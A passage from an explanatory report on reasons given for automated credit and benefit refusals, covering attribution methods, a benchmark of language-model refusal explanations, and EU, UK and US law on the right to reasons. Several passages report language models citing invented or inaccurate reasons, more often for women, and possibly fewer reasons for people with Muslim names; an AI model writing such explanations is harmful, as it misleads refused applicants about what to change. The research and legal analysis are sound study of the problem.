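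Even when refused applicants are compared only with people who just passed, the leading reason for refusal can depend on which of those people are chosen. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, compared each refused applicant in simulated data with 50 who had only just passed, chosen either at random or by similarity to the refused applicant. Switching between the two methods changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula behind the simulation changed it for only about 7%.

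One applicant, chosen as an extreme case, had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random reference group also used 53% on average but had fewer late payments, so the leading reason was late payment. Everyone in the similar reference group had paid late too, but they used only 27% of their limits, so the leading reason became heavy use of credit. Both facts raised this applicant's risk in the simulation, so either reason would be true. A lender that always chose its reference group the same way would be consistent, but another lender with the same model could give the same person a different true reason.

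Shanklin and colleagues also question how the bank's method treats factors that work together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy credit use raise the score by 4, but only together, while late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. The method splits the 4 equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet reducing credit use would lower the score by 4, more than fixing either named problem. If the credit bureau had recorded credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

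Ranking factors by what each would change on its own also fails in some cases. If a model adds a penalty when at least one of two facts is present, and both are present, removing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of the penalty to either fact.

### A true reason that fixes nothing

Under benefit rules, any one of several conditions is often enough for a refusal. Arunkumar V's *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* gives the example of a family applying for public housing that has net assets of more than $100,000 and also owns a home it could live in. Under the federal rules, each fact bars admission by itself. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, received the rules and the application, explained that the family's assets exceeded the limit, and cited the correct regulation. If the family brings its assets under the limit and applies again, the agency will refuse it again because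 of the home.

Arunkumar calls an explanation *recourse-valid* if changing some or all of the facts it cites could turn the refusal into an approval while every other fact stays the same. Facts that define the request must also stay the same, even if the explanation cites them. Otherwise, an explanation could qualify because a student who was refused one kind of grant could ask for another, which wouldn't solve the original problem.

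The housing explanation fails because each ground is enough for a refusal on its own. The family has to overcome both to be approved, and if it only lowered its assets, it would still be refused because of the home. Citing a single ground works only if it shares a changeable fact with each of the others. For example, if one rule barred students who work too few hours and another barred students with a full meal plan, leaving college would get around both, so a letter that cited either rule and mentioned the person's student status would be enough.

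### How often does this happen?

To measure the problem, Arunkumar encoded seven rule systems. Four control access to computer resources, and three cover US food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, citing only one ground was not enough for at least 95% of refusals that had several. The seventh was an exception because its grounds shared a fact.

Refusals with several grounds made up 2,176 (70%) of the benchmark's 3,108 possible refusals of food assistance. The share among real refusals may differ, because the benchmark counts every combination of facts once, however rare it is among applicants, and many combinations contain several disqualifying facts. The rules are also simplified. Each system has at most ten facts, and the food-assistance version covers only people who live alone.

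Twenty models then wrote 141,750 explanations of sampled refusals. The standard prompt contained the rules and an instruction to write two to four sentences for an audit log. Another language model listed the facts cited in each explanation, and a program checked whether changing those facts could lead to an approval. Arunkumar labeled 200 explanations by hand, and 95% of these labels matched the results of this procedure.

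For refusals with several grounds, checking whether the explanation gave a ground the rules had applied was no better than guessing at spotting the failures. The check scored 0.49 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.93 for smaller models explaining refusals with one ground. Among explanations that gave at least one ground in full, 37% still left the person refused.

Language models judging the explanations made the same mistake, rating 84–89% of them correct or nearly so. These ratings barely separated the explanations that could help from those that couldn't (0.56 to 0.62). Asking the models whether the person would be approved after changing the cited facts worked much better. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 and Gemma-4-31B 0.92, though Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67. An agency could therefore use such a judge, but would first need to test it on cases with known answers.

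The models varied widely in how often their explanations were recourse-valid when a refusal had several grounds:

| Models | Standard prompt | Prompt that also asks for every rule |
|---|---|---|
| 11 small open models | 0.23–0.70 | 0.55–0.91 |
| 4 larger open models | 0.44–0.97 | 0.84–0.98 |
| 5 frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.92–0.99 | 0.96–0.99 |

The frontier models did well overall, but their average score fell to 0.84 with four or more grounds, and small open models fell to 0.12. Letting models reason first, or reason more, raised the scores of four open models from 0.40–0.77 to 0.89–0.99 under the standard prompt.

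Asking for every rule takes one extra sentence in the prompt. It raised the rate by between 0.14 and 0.61 for the 14 open models that had started below 0.90, and by at most 0.05 for the frontier models. But the small models also cited more facts, 4.6 on average instead of 3.3, and for ten of the 11 small models, a larger share of those facts was irrelevant to the refusal.

Asking three of the small models to say exactly what the person should change made little difference. The measure is also lenient, because an explanation counts as recourse-valid if *some* change to the facts it cites would lead to an approval, even if the explanation recommends a different change. With this prompt, 25–34% of the explanations were recourse-valid, but following the advice as written led to an approval only 17–21% of the time.

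Giving these three models every ground, computed from the rules, helped them most. They then averaged 0.95, which supports determining the grounds before a model writes the letter. A model that has to explain a decision without seeing the rules can do much worse. When Arunkumar took the rules away from Gemma-4-31B, its rate fell from 0.97 to 0.58 overall, and from 1.00 to 0.15 on public housing.

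### Different true reasons, the same dead end

Suppose two families with identical assets and homes are both denied. One letter mentions only the assets and the other only the home. Both letters are true. The first family spends down its savings, the second gives up its house, and both apply again. Each is then denied for the reason the other was given the first time.

Sending both families the letter about assets would make the reasons uniform without helping either family. Models may produce this kind of uniformity without being told to. In a side experiment with an invented set of rules, Arunkumar looked at explanations that gave only one of several valid grounds. Any two of five open models picked the same ground 60–80% of the time, compared with the 37–48% expected if they had chosen at random. An agency that compared letters from two such models could be reassured by their agreement,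 even though both had left out the same grounds. To notice the omission, it would have to compare each letter with the full list of grounds for that case.

A single reason is often enough when a refusal has only one ground. Arunkumar cites user studies by Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) in which people who received reason codes for such refusals succeeded as often as people who were told what to change. For refusals with several grounds, the only evidence of how readers respond comes from six language models that played the applicant. They chose changes that dealt with every ground in 1–4% of trials when given one reason, and in 11–96%, depending on the model, when given all the reasons. Real applicants might do better or worse, especially with a long list.

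Even a complete list can't help someone who was refused because of a fact they can't change, such as citizenship. In the three benefit systems, 45–86% of the refusals with several grounds involved such a fact, although these shares also count every combination of facts equally. Their letter should say plainly that no change would make them eligible for this program. Otherwise they may give up their savings or their home to fix the other grounds and still be refused. Arunkumar did not measure whether the models' explanations ever include this.

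## What explanation does European law require for credit and benefit decisions?

In Europe, people turned down by a lender or benefits agency have several overlapping rights to an explanation. The main ones come from the EU's privacy law (the General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), the AI Act, and the much older duty of public authorities to give reasons. (The Digital Services Act has separate rules for online platforms.) These rights are meant to give each person adequate reasons, but it is much less clear whether any of them requires giving the same reasons to people in the same position.

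### Which decisions does the GDPR cover?

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about an individual that are based solely on automated processing and that have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, according to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023). The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The restriction does not apply if a contract makes the automated decision necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the person must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision. Benefits agencies would usually rely on a law, which must contain its own suitable safeguards.

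Article 15(1)(h) also gives people the right to obtain, on request, "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decision, along with its significance and likely consequences. Articles 13 and 14 require organizations to provide similar information without being asked.

The word "solely" in Article 22 excludes many benefit decisions. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) gives the example of fraud-detection software that only selects people for officials to investigate. Michigan's food-assistance tool, which flags cases for staff to decide, would probably fall outside Article 22 too if staff really use their own judgment.

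The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) limited this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells scores to banks, which then decide whether to lend. The CJEU held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the CJEU was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank were treated as making a decision, the customer would have no right to ask the agency about the score, and the bank might not know how the agency had calculated it.

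Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions* points out that the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. The same reasoning might apply to a caseworker who follows a risk score almost every time. But SCHUFA and the bank were separate companies, so a court would have to extend the ruling to software and staff in the same agency.

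### Is there a right to an explanation?

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions made about them. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals aren't binding, and Article 22 doesn't list an explanation among its safeguards. On a narrow reading, the right to information about "the logic involved" covered only a general description of the system, which a company could write once and send to everyone. Explanations would then have been consistent, but nearly useless for contesting a particular refusal. On the broad reading, people were entitled to the reasons for a decision because they couldn't contest it without them.

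By 2024, AlgoSoc thought the broad reading was prevailing. In the SCHUFA case, an Advocate General, who advises the Court, had concluded that people should learn both how the company calculated their score and why they received that score.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet found her uncreditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold further information, and lost in 2019. It still gave CK nothing more, and the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

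Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it gave her indicated that her credit was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this information was false, because the actual assessment had led to her being refused.

The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The organization must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. Sending an algorithm or a detailed description of every step isn't enough. The duty to explain applies even when the system is complicated. If the actual assessment of CK differed from the one described to her, Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain the difference.

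The words "actually applied" in effect require an explanation to be faithful. The case did not involve a language model, but an invented reason, such as GPT-4o-mini's false claim about the Saudi employees' experience, should fail this standard even if it is well written.

### Can a lender just say what would have changed the result?

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result, but left that for the Austrian court to decide. For example, a lender could write, "We would have approved your application if your monthly income had been €300 higher."

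For a scoring model, the lender can check a statement about how a different income would have affected the decision by changing the income and running the model again. This partly answers Douglas, who argues that a right to explanation is feasible only for models simple enough to interpret. Rerunning the model shows exactly how one change affects the result, even if nobody can trace what happens inside. This works less well when a language model makes the decision, because the result might change on a second run with the same income.

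The explanations European law requires don't have to match for people with the same case. Suppose a lender refuses two identical applicants, and each would have been approved with either €300 more income or a loan €2,000 smaller. The lender could tell one applicant about the income and the other about the loan size. Both statements would be true, and a national court could find both sufficient.

One part of the ruling does tend to make explanations more alike, because it requires that a person be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. Suppose software in a European benefits agency had refused Ana and Ben after checking each person's income and proof of rent. An answer to Ben that mentioned only the rent would probably not meet this requirement, because he wouldn't know that the software had used his income. Full answers to Ana and Ben should therefore overlap more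 than their original letters did, but each of them would have to ask for one.

The right of access also lets people check their data. If the agency had counted a gift that Ben never received, he could find the false figure by asking for his data, even if the agency had explained its procedure well.

### Trade secrets and other people's scores

The Vienna court had appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

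That list would have let CK check whether the company treated other people the same way, but the CJEU did not give her a right to it. When an organization believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when a trade secret was at stake.

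*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes the ruling as a first step, but notes that consumers still can't directly demand the weights in a credit score. A judge or regulator could now compare CK's score with others to test whether the explanation she received was accurate, but the ruling doesn't require anyone to check that similar people received similar explanations.

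The same paper cites Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since November 2026. If automated processing plays a part in a creditworthiness check, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their view and request a review. The check doesn't have to be fully automated, so this right applies to some loan decisions where the GDPR's doesn't. The explanation still covers only the consumer's own assessment.

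### What the AI Act adds

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a person or organization bases on an AI system's output. The organization that uses the system, which the Act calls the *deployer*, must give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This duty applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

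The right covers high-risk systems in nearly all the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, which include public benefits and credit. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that tools for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but tools for detecting financial fraud don't. Systems that do only a narrow procedural or preparatory task can also be exempt from the high-risk category. AlgoSoc worries that companies will overuse this exemption, but it doesn't apply to systems that profile people, so most credit scoring should remain within the rules.

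Article 86 may also not apply to the simplest benefits systems, because the AI Act's preamble says the Act should not cover software that only executes rules written by people. If such software rejected Ana's claim, she would have to rely on the GDPR, which applies to automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

The right under Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere, so it mainly matters for decisions that people make with help from AI. If Ben lost his benefit for not sending documents that a worker requested after software flagged his case, the GDPR might not entitle him to an explanation, because a person made the decision. Under Article 86, the agency should tell him about the flag as well as the missing documents.

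*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by BEUC, the main European consumer organization, argues that courts should read Article 86 in light of *Dun & Bradstreet*. BEUC also wants official guidelines that encourage deployers to explain decisions without being asked and to give reasons when they refuse a request for an explanation. Article 86 does not mention comparing one person's explanation with another's.

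### Was Article 86 postponed?

In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the AI Act's high-risk rules, but not the right to an explanation in Article 86. This is easy to miss. For example, *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the new dates for high-risk systems without mentioning that right.

Article 86 did not move. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amendments go from Article 77 straight to Article 95. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, an official page that labels new and amended passages, shows no changes to the article. It therefore kept the Act's general start date:

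| Rules | Date |
|---|---|
| Article 86 | Applies from August 2, 2026 |
| Main high-risk rules for systems listed in Annex III, including credit and benefits | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| Main high-risk rules for AI in regulated products | Apply from August 2, 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by August 2, 2030 |

The right may still be of little use before December 2027. Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, but most of Article 6, which determines whether a system is high-risk, has been postponed. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A refused borrower could answer that Annex III already identifies the high-risk systems, and that the EU would have postponed Article 86 too if it had wanted to.

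A rule for older systems may be a bigger obstacle. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if its design later changes significantly. For credit and benefit systems, that date most naturally means December 2, 2027. Read literally, the rule exempts every such system in use today. A lender could then keep an unchanged system for years without having to explain its decisions under Article 86, while public authorities would have until 2030 to comply. Article 86's start date stayed the same, but this rule may delay its practical effect.

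Bulgarian courts have asked the CJEU about Article 86 in two cases, but these may not resolve this. In one, a phone company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and the customer argued that Article 86 covered the company's automatic fee calculation, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). In the other, the court asked, among other things, whether it is enough for an expert to have checked the system's result, according to a list of the questions on EU Law Radar. Both cases were pending in May 2026, when Smith (2026) wrote in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that neither could yet succeed on the basis of Article 86. Both courts had sent their questions before the article applied.

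### The duty of public authorities to give reasons

Benefits agencies had to give reasons long before either regulation. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the duty to give reasons part of the right to good administration. The article binds only the EU's own institutions, but the CJEU has applied a similar duty, as a general principle, to national authorities when they implement EU law. National law governs most benefit decisions, so the details of the duty vary by country.

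In Germany, a written decision on social benefits must normally state the main facts and legal grounds behind it. An agency may omit these reasons when it issues many similar decisions or uses automated equipment, if the circumstances don't call for them. The recipient then has a year to request them. The duty to explain is therefore weakest for routine automated decisions, and two people with the same case may receive different explanations because only one of them asked.

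French law comes closer to letting people compare the grounds for their decisions. When an administrative decision about a person relies on an algorithm, that person can ask how far the algorithm contributed, which data it used, what operations it performed, and which parameters and weights it applied to their situation. Since the weights should be the same for everyone processed under the same rules, two people could compare their answers and spot a discrepancy. France's Constitutional Council also ruled in 2018 that an authority may not base such a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless the authority controls and validates the changes.

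A duty to give reasons can also require an authority to take account of its earlier decisions. In a 1975 case about Belgian wallpaper makers, the CJEU held that the European Commission may give brief reasons when it follows an established line of decisions, but must explain its reasoning when it goes appreciably further than those decisions. This resembles Schauer's view of reasons as commitments. But someone like Ben could complain that the agency had departed from its earlier decisions only if he knew about them.

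### Planned changes in the EU and new rules in Britain

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a wider package on data law, separate from the AI Act amendments. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would remove the rule that automated decisions are prohibited with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), national governments then appeared to drop the change in a draft compromise.

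The package later stalled. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that governments had removed a planned vote from the agenda and left the package to Ireland, which took over the EU Council presidency in July 2026. The proposal was not yet law, so the existing Article 22 still applied.

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organizations may now automate significant decisions much more freely, although stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. A decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, so having a worker merely click "approve" shouldn't be enough to avoid the rules.

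People in the UK must still receive information about the decision and be able to respond to it, contest it and get a human to intervene. They also keep the right to ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may take *Dun & Bradstreet* into account but don't have to follow it. The UK reform mostly affects when organizations may automate decisions, and it adds no duty to give the same reasons to people whose cases are the same.

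### Does equality law fill the gap?

The EU also has a general principle of equal treatment, which forbids public authorities from treating comparable situations differently without an objective justification. It binds EU institutions, and national authorities when they implement EU law. The principle is easier to apply when one of two identical applicants gets a benefit and the other doesn't. It is harder to apply to Ana and Ben, because both were rightly refused. Ben would have to persuade a court that receiving a less useful reason is itself unequal treatment.

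English law offers him even less. In *Gallaher* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that equal treatment isn't a separate principle of administrative law. Consistency is generally desirable but not an absolute rule, though unjustified differences can help show that a decision was irrational.

Non-discrimination law also binds private lenders, but it covers only differences connected with a protected characteristic, so a bank that gives identical customers different reasons at random does not discriminate. EU directives protect against racial discrimination in benefits and services, and against sex discrimination in services and many social security schemes. The directive on religion, disability, age and sexual orientation covers only work, though many countries' own laws go further. If lenders gave Muslim customers fewer reasons, as Veldanda's small experiment suggests could happen, a claim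 of religious discrimination would depend on national law.

Some group disparities in explanations could still be unlawful. For example, the letters about the Saudi employees were wrong about the most important factor far more often for women than for men. If a European employer sent such letters, women could argue that a neutral system put them at a particular disadvantage, which is the test for indirect discrimination. The employer would then have to justify the system. It is uncertain whether a court would accept a worse explanation as a disadvantage when it didn't affect the decision. The women's argument would be stronger if the false reasons had led them to give up a promotion or miss an appeal.

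Such a claim is hard to prove because each person usually sees only their own letter. CJEU case law on employment helps a little. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that if a pay system is completely opaque and women in a fairly large group earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that it isn't discriminating. In *Meister* (2012), it held that a rejected job applicant had no right to find out whether the employer had hired someone else, but that an employer's refusal to disclose anything could count as evidence against it.

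The 2026 amendments to the AI Act make comparisons somewhat easier. Providers and deployers may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This permission doesn't require a lender or agency to check its letters for bias. Equality bodies can request documents that the Act requires companies to keep, but most record-keeping duties for credit and benefit systems don't begin until December 2027, so for now these bodies may have little to request.

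## What explanation does United States law require for credit and benefit decisions?

The United States has no general right to an explanation of an automated decision. Two federal laws from the 1970s require lenders to give reasons, the Constitution and each program's rules require benefits agencies to give them, and a few states are adding laws on automated decisions. The federal duties predate the software and apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. The credit rules come closer than anything in European law to requiring the same reasons for the same case, because they limit which of the true reasons a lender may give.

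### What must a lender tell someone it refuses?

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) fills in the details through Regulation B and an official commentary. A lender that follows the commentary in good faith has a defense if a court later reads the law differently.

Section 1002.9 of the regulation covers adverse action notices. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send one. According to CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must meet these conditions:

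- They must be specific and include the principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to mention internal policy or a score that was too low.
- They must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- If the lender used a scoring system, it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even one that would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car.

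There is no fixed number of reasons, but the commentary advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

The commentary also covers a case much like Ben's letter about the rent. If an application lacks a document but the lender has enough information to decide, the lender may refuse it but may not give the missing document as the reason. If Ana and Ben had applied for a loan and both earned too little, the lender would have to give both of them low income as the reason, even if Ben had also forgotten a document. It could refuse Ben for an incomplete application only if it couldn't decide without the document.

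These rules still allow unequal explanations. Instead of giving reasons, a lender may tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them, so if two people are refused on the same ground and only one asks, the other may not learn why. The lender also doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, and can just write "length of residence". Naming only the factor avoids wrongly stating whether it helped or hurt the applicant, as GPT-4o-mini did with work experience, but the applicant has to guess what the problem was.

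### Adequate and inadequate reasons

Lenders can use the sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One has a checklist of 23 reasons, in effect a short list of reason codes, and a space for others. If none of the 23 is accurate, the lender must write in the real reason instead of ticking the closest one.

| What the lender relied on | Inadequate reason | Adequate reason |
|---|---|---|
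| A low score, mainly because of recent inquiries | "You did not reach our minimum score" | "Number of recent inquiries on credit bureau report" |
| Too few references from banks, the only kind it counts | "Insufficient credit references" | "Insufficient bank references" |
| Missed payments shown in a credit report | "We used information from your credit report" | "Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others" |
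| The applicant's occupation | "Insufficient projected income" | "Type of occupation" |
| Where a cardholder shops | "Purchasing history" | The type of shop or goods that counted against the cardholder |

The inadequate reasons in the last two rows come from CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), which the agency has since withdrawn. They show how a language model's paraphrase could break the law. If the reason code is "type of occupation" and the model rewrites it as a friendly sentence about the applicant's likely future income, the letter gives a different reason.

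Regulation B excuses some mistakes in notices if they were mechanical, electronic or clerical and the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent them. A lender might argue that a reason invented by a language model was an electronic error. The argument would be weak if the lender never compared its letters with the codes.

### Which reasons count as principal?

The commentary does not require any particular method for picking reasons from a score. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* gives two acceptable ones. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. An invented example with a pass mark of 100 shows that the two methods can disagree:

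| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 35 | **15** |
| Time in job | 10 | 22 | **12** | 20 | 10 |
| Credit history | 30 | 38 | **8** | 42 | **12** |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 18 | 3 | 23 | 8 |
| Total | 75 | 102 | 27 | 120 | 45 |

A notice with two reasons would list time in job and credit history under one method, and income and credit history under the other. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore lawfully give the same person different reasons.

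Different reasons from a single lender are harder to defend. Alice's two SHAP lists, from the same model for the same application, had no factors in common. If all six factors were principal reasons, each list left out three, and if only three were, at least one list was wrong. The lender could reply that the factors were nearly tied and that six reasons would be too many to help her. The regulation sets no explicit limit on how much a method's results may vary between runs. But the commentary accepts other methods only if their results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes, and a method that often gives different reasons for the same decision would be hard to justify under that standard.

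Regulation B treats any system other than a statistically validated scoring system as "judgmental", and the reasons a lender gives must then relate to factors reviewed by "the person making the decision". If a lender let a language model decide, there would be no such person. The lender could show which facts were in the prompt, but not which of them the model relied on.

### Reasons from a credit report

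The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) adds duties when a lender uses a report from a credit bureau or a similar agency. Under section 1681m of the U.S. Code, the lender must name the agency, explain that the agency didn't make the decision, and tell the applicant about their right to get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries.

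These key factors explain the bureau's score, while the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. The commentary treats disclosing each as a separate duty, so one letter may contain two different lists that are both correct. For example, an applicant's score may be low because of old debts, while the lender refuses the loan because of the applicant's income.

The FCRA can also give people different information about the same fact. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) points out that when a lender refuses a borrower after checking their rental history, the borrower's rights depend on how the lender got the record. Two people could be refused over the same kind of late rent payment. If the record came from a reporting agency, the borrower learns which agency supplied it and how to dispute it. If it came straight from the landlord, the FCRA only lets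 the borrower ask in writing, within 60 days, about the nature of the information. ECOA entitles both borrowers to the principal reason, but the first can correct a mistake much more easily.

An applicant can sue over a bad ECOA notice for actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. But most courts have held that individuals can't sue over a missing FCRA notice, which leaves enforcement to regulators.

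### What happened to the guidance on complex algorithms?

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) says that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender therefore can't lawfully use a model to refuse credit if it can't explain the refusals. Circular 2023-03 later gave the examples about occupation and shopping.

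CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars and dozens of other documents on May 12, 2025. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, acting director Russell Vought wrote that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not enforce or rely on the documents during its review.

The withdrawal did not change lenders' duties to applicants. The circulars were policy statements that created no legal duties. They interpreted the statute, the regulation and the commentary, which still require specific and accurate reasons. Appendix C to the regulation, for instance, bars lenders from simply ticking the closest reason listed on a form. NCLC (2025), a consumer-law advocacy center, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court. A judge may find the reasoning persuasive but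 doesn't have to follow it.

The larger change may be that federal examiners check compliance less often. Hudson Cook's *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* (2026) relays a report that the CFPB expected to conduct fewer than 70 examinations in 2026, all virtual. The agency averaged more than 600 "supervisory events" a year from 2020 to 2024. That category may be broader than examinations, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the drop is clearly steep. Enforcement now depends more on state regulators and private lawsuits.

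### What if one group gets worse explanations?

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognized *disparate impact* claims. A borrower could challenge a neutral practice that hurt one group more than others, even if the lender meant no harm. The lender then had to show a business need that it couldn't reasonably meet in a less harmful way. A rule the CFPB issued in April removed this test. As NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* explains, a claim under the regulation now requires proof that the lender intentionally treated people differently. That still includes using neutral criteria as a proxy for a protected trait in order to help or hurt a group. The rule did not change section 1002.9.

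It therefore matters least when an explanation is false. Suppose a lender's letters contained GPT-4o-mini's error about work experience, which gave false reasons to women more often than to men. A woman who received a false reason could still complain that her notice was inaccurate, without showing how the lender treated anyone else. She would lose only the claim that neutral software had discriminated against women as a group.

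The rule matters more when every letter is accurate but one group's letters are less helpful. A letter that meets the minimum in section 1002.9 is lawful under that section even if other people get better ones. Anyone who wanted more would have to prove discrimination. ECOA covers every aspect of a credit transaction, so a lender that deliberately wrote fuller letters to men would still break the law. But if a model tended to give people with Muslim names fewer reasons, as in Veldanda's small experiment, a claim under Regulation B would probably fail because nobody chose that result.

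The claim would also have been difficult under the old regulation, which tied the test to a lender's "determination of creditworthiness", a step that comes before the letter. The commentary, however, referred more broadly to any "creditor practice".

The case is harder if the lender puts a customer's sex in the prompt and the letter changes because of it. The customer could argue that this isn't a neutral practice, and the lender would answer that it never intended the difference. The new text doesn't settle whose intention counts when a language model writes the letter.

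Borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015, and under some state laws. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may cover lending decisions with a disparate impact. Courts also don't have to accept the CFPB's reading of ECOA. Fair-housing and technology groups are challenging the rule in federal court in Washington, but did not ask the judge to suspend it in the meantime. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the written arguments run until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal.

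A separate rule in May 2026 removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. This makes it harder for outsiders to check whether lenders give similar businesses similar reasons.

### Why benefits agencies must explain themselves

For benefits, the starting point is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional guarantee of due process requires a hearing before welfare payments are cut off. New York City had been holding a full hearing only afterward, and someone who is wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on while they wait. The recipient must get "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons", and the official who decides must state the reasons and the evidence for the decision.

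The Court found no constitutional fault in the content of New York's notices. But recipients there also met a caseworker, who explained the agency's doubts about their eligibility. An agency that automates its notices and drops that meeting can't assume an equally brief letter is enough.

*Goldberg* concerned people who already received benefits. The Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants like Ana and Ben have the same constitutional protection, though most appeals courts that have considered the question say they do. Federal program rules require written reasons in either case. The main requirements for a notice of a cut are:

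| | Medicaid | Food assistance (SNAP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | A clear statement of the specific reasons | The reason for the action |
| Legal basis | The regulation, or change in law, that supports the action | Not required |
| Language | Plain and accessible | Easily understandable |
| Usual warning before a cut | At least 10 days | At least 10 days |

A SNAP agency that refuses an application must explain the basis for the refusal. "You do not meet the program's requirements" should not be enough. Ben's letter about the rent is more likely to be sufficient, because the SNAP rules have no obvious equivalent of the ban in the credit commentary. That ban stops a lender from citing a missing document when the income figure already decides the case. Ben might therefore have a stronger right to hear about his income from a bank than from the food-assistance office.

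### Three states whose notices failed

In 2011, adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho learned that the state had cut their Medicaid budgets for community care. A formula set each person's budget from an assessment of their needs. The state's notices gave the new amount but not why it had fallen, and the state at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge temporarily blocked the cuts, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015.

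The following year the judge held that the formula itself was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The judge ordered Idaho to test the formula regularly, send notices that explained reductions, and make sure participants had someone suitable to help them appeal. Better notices alone would not have been enough, because even an accurate explanation of a badly built formula does not correct the person's budget.

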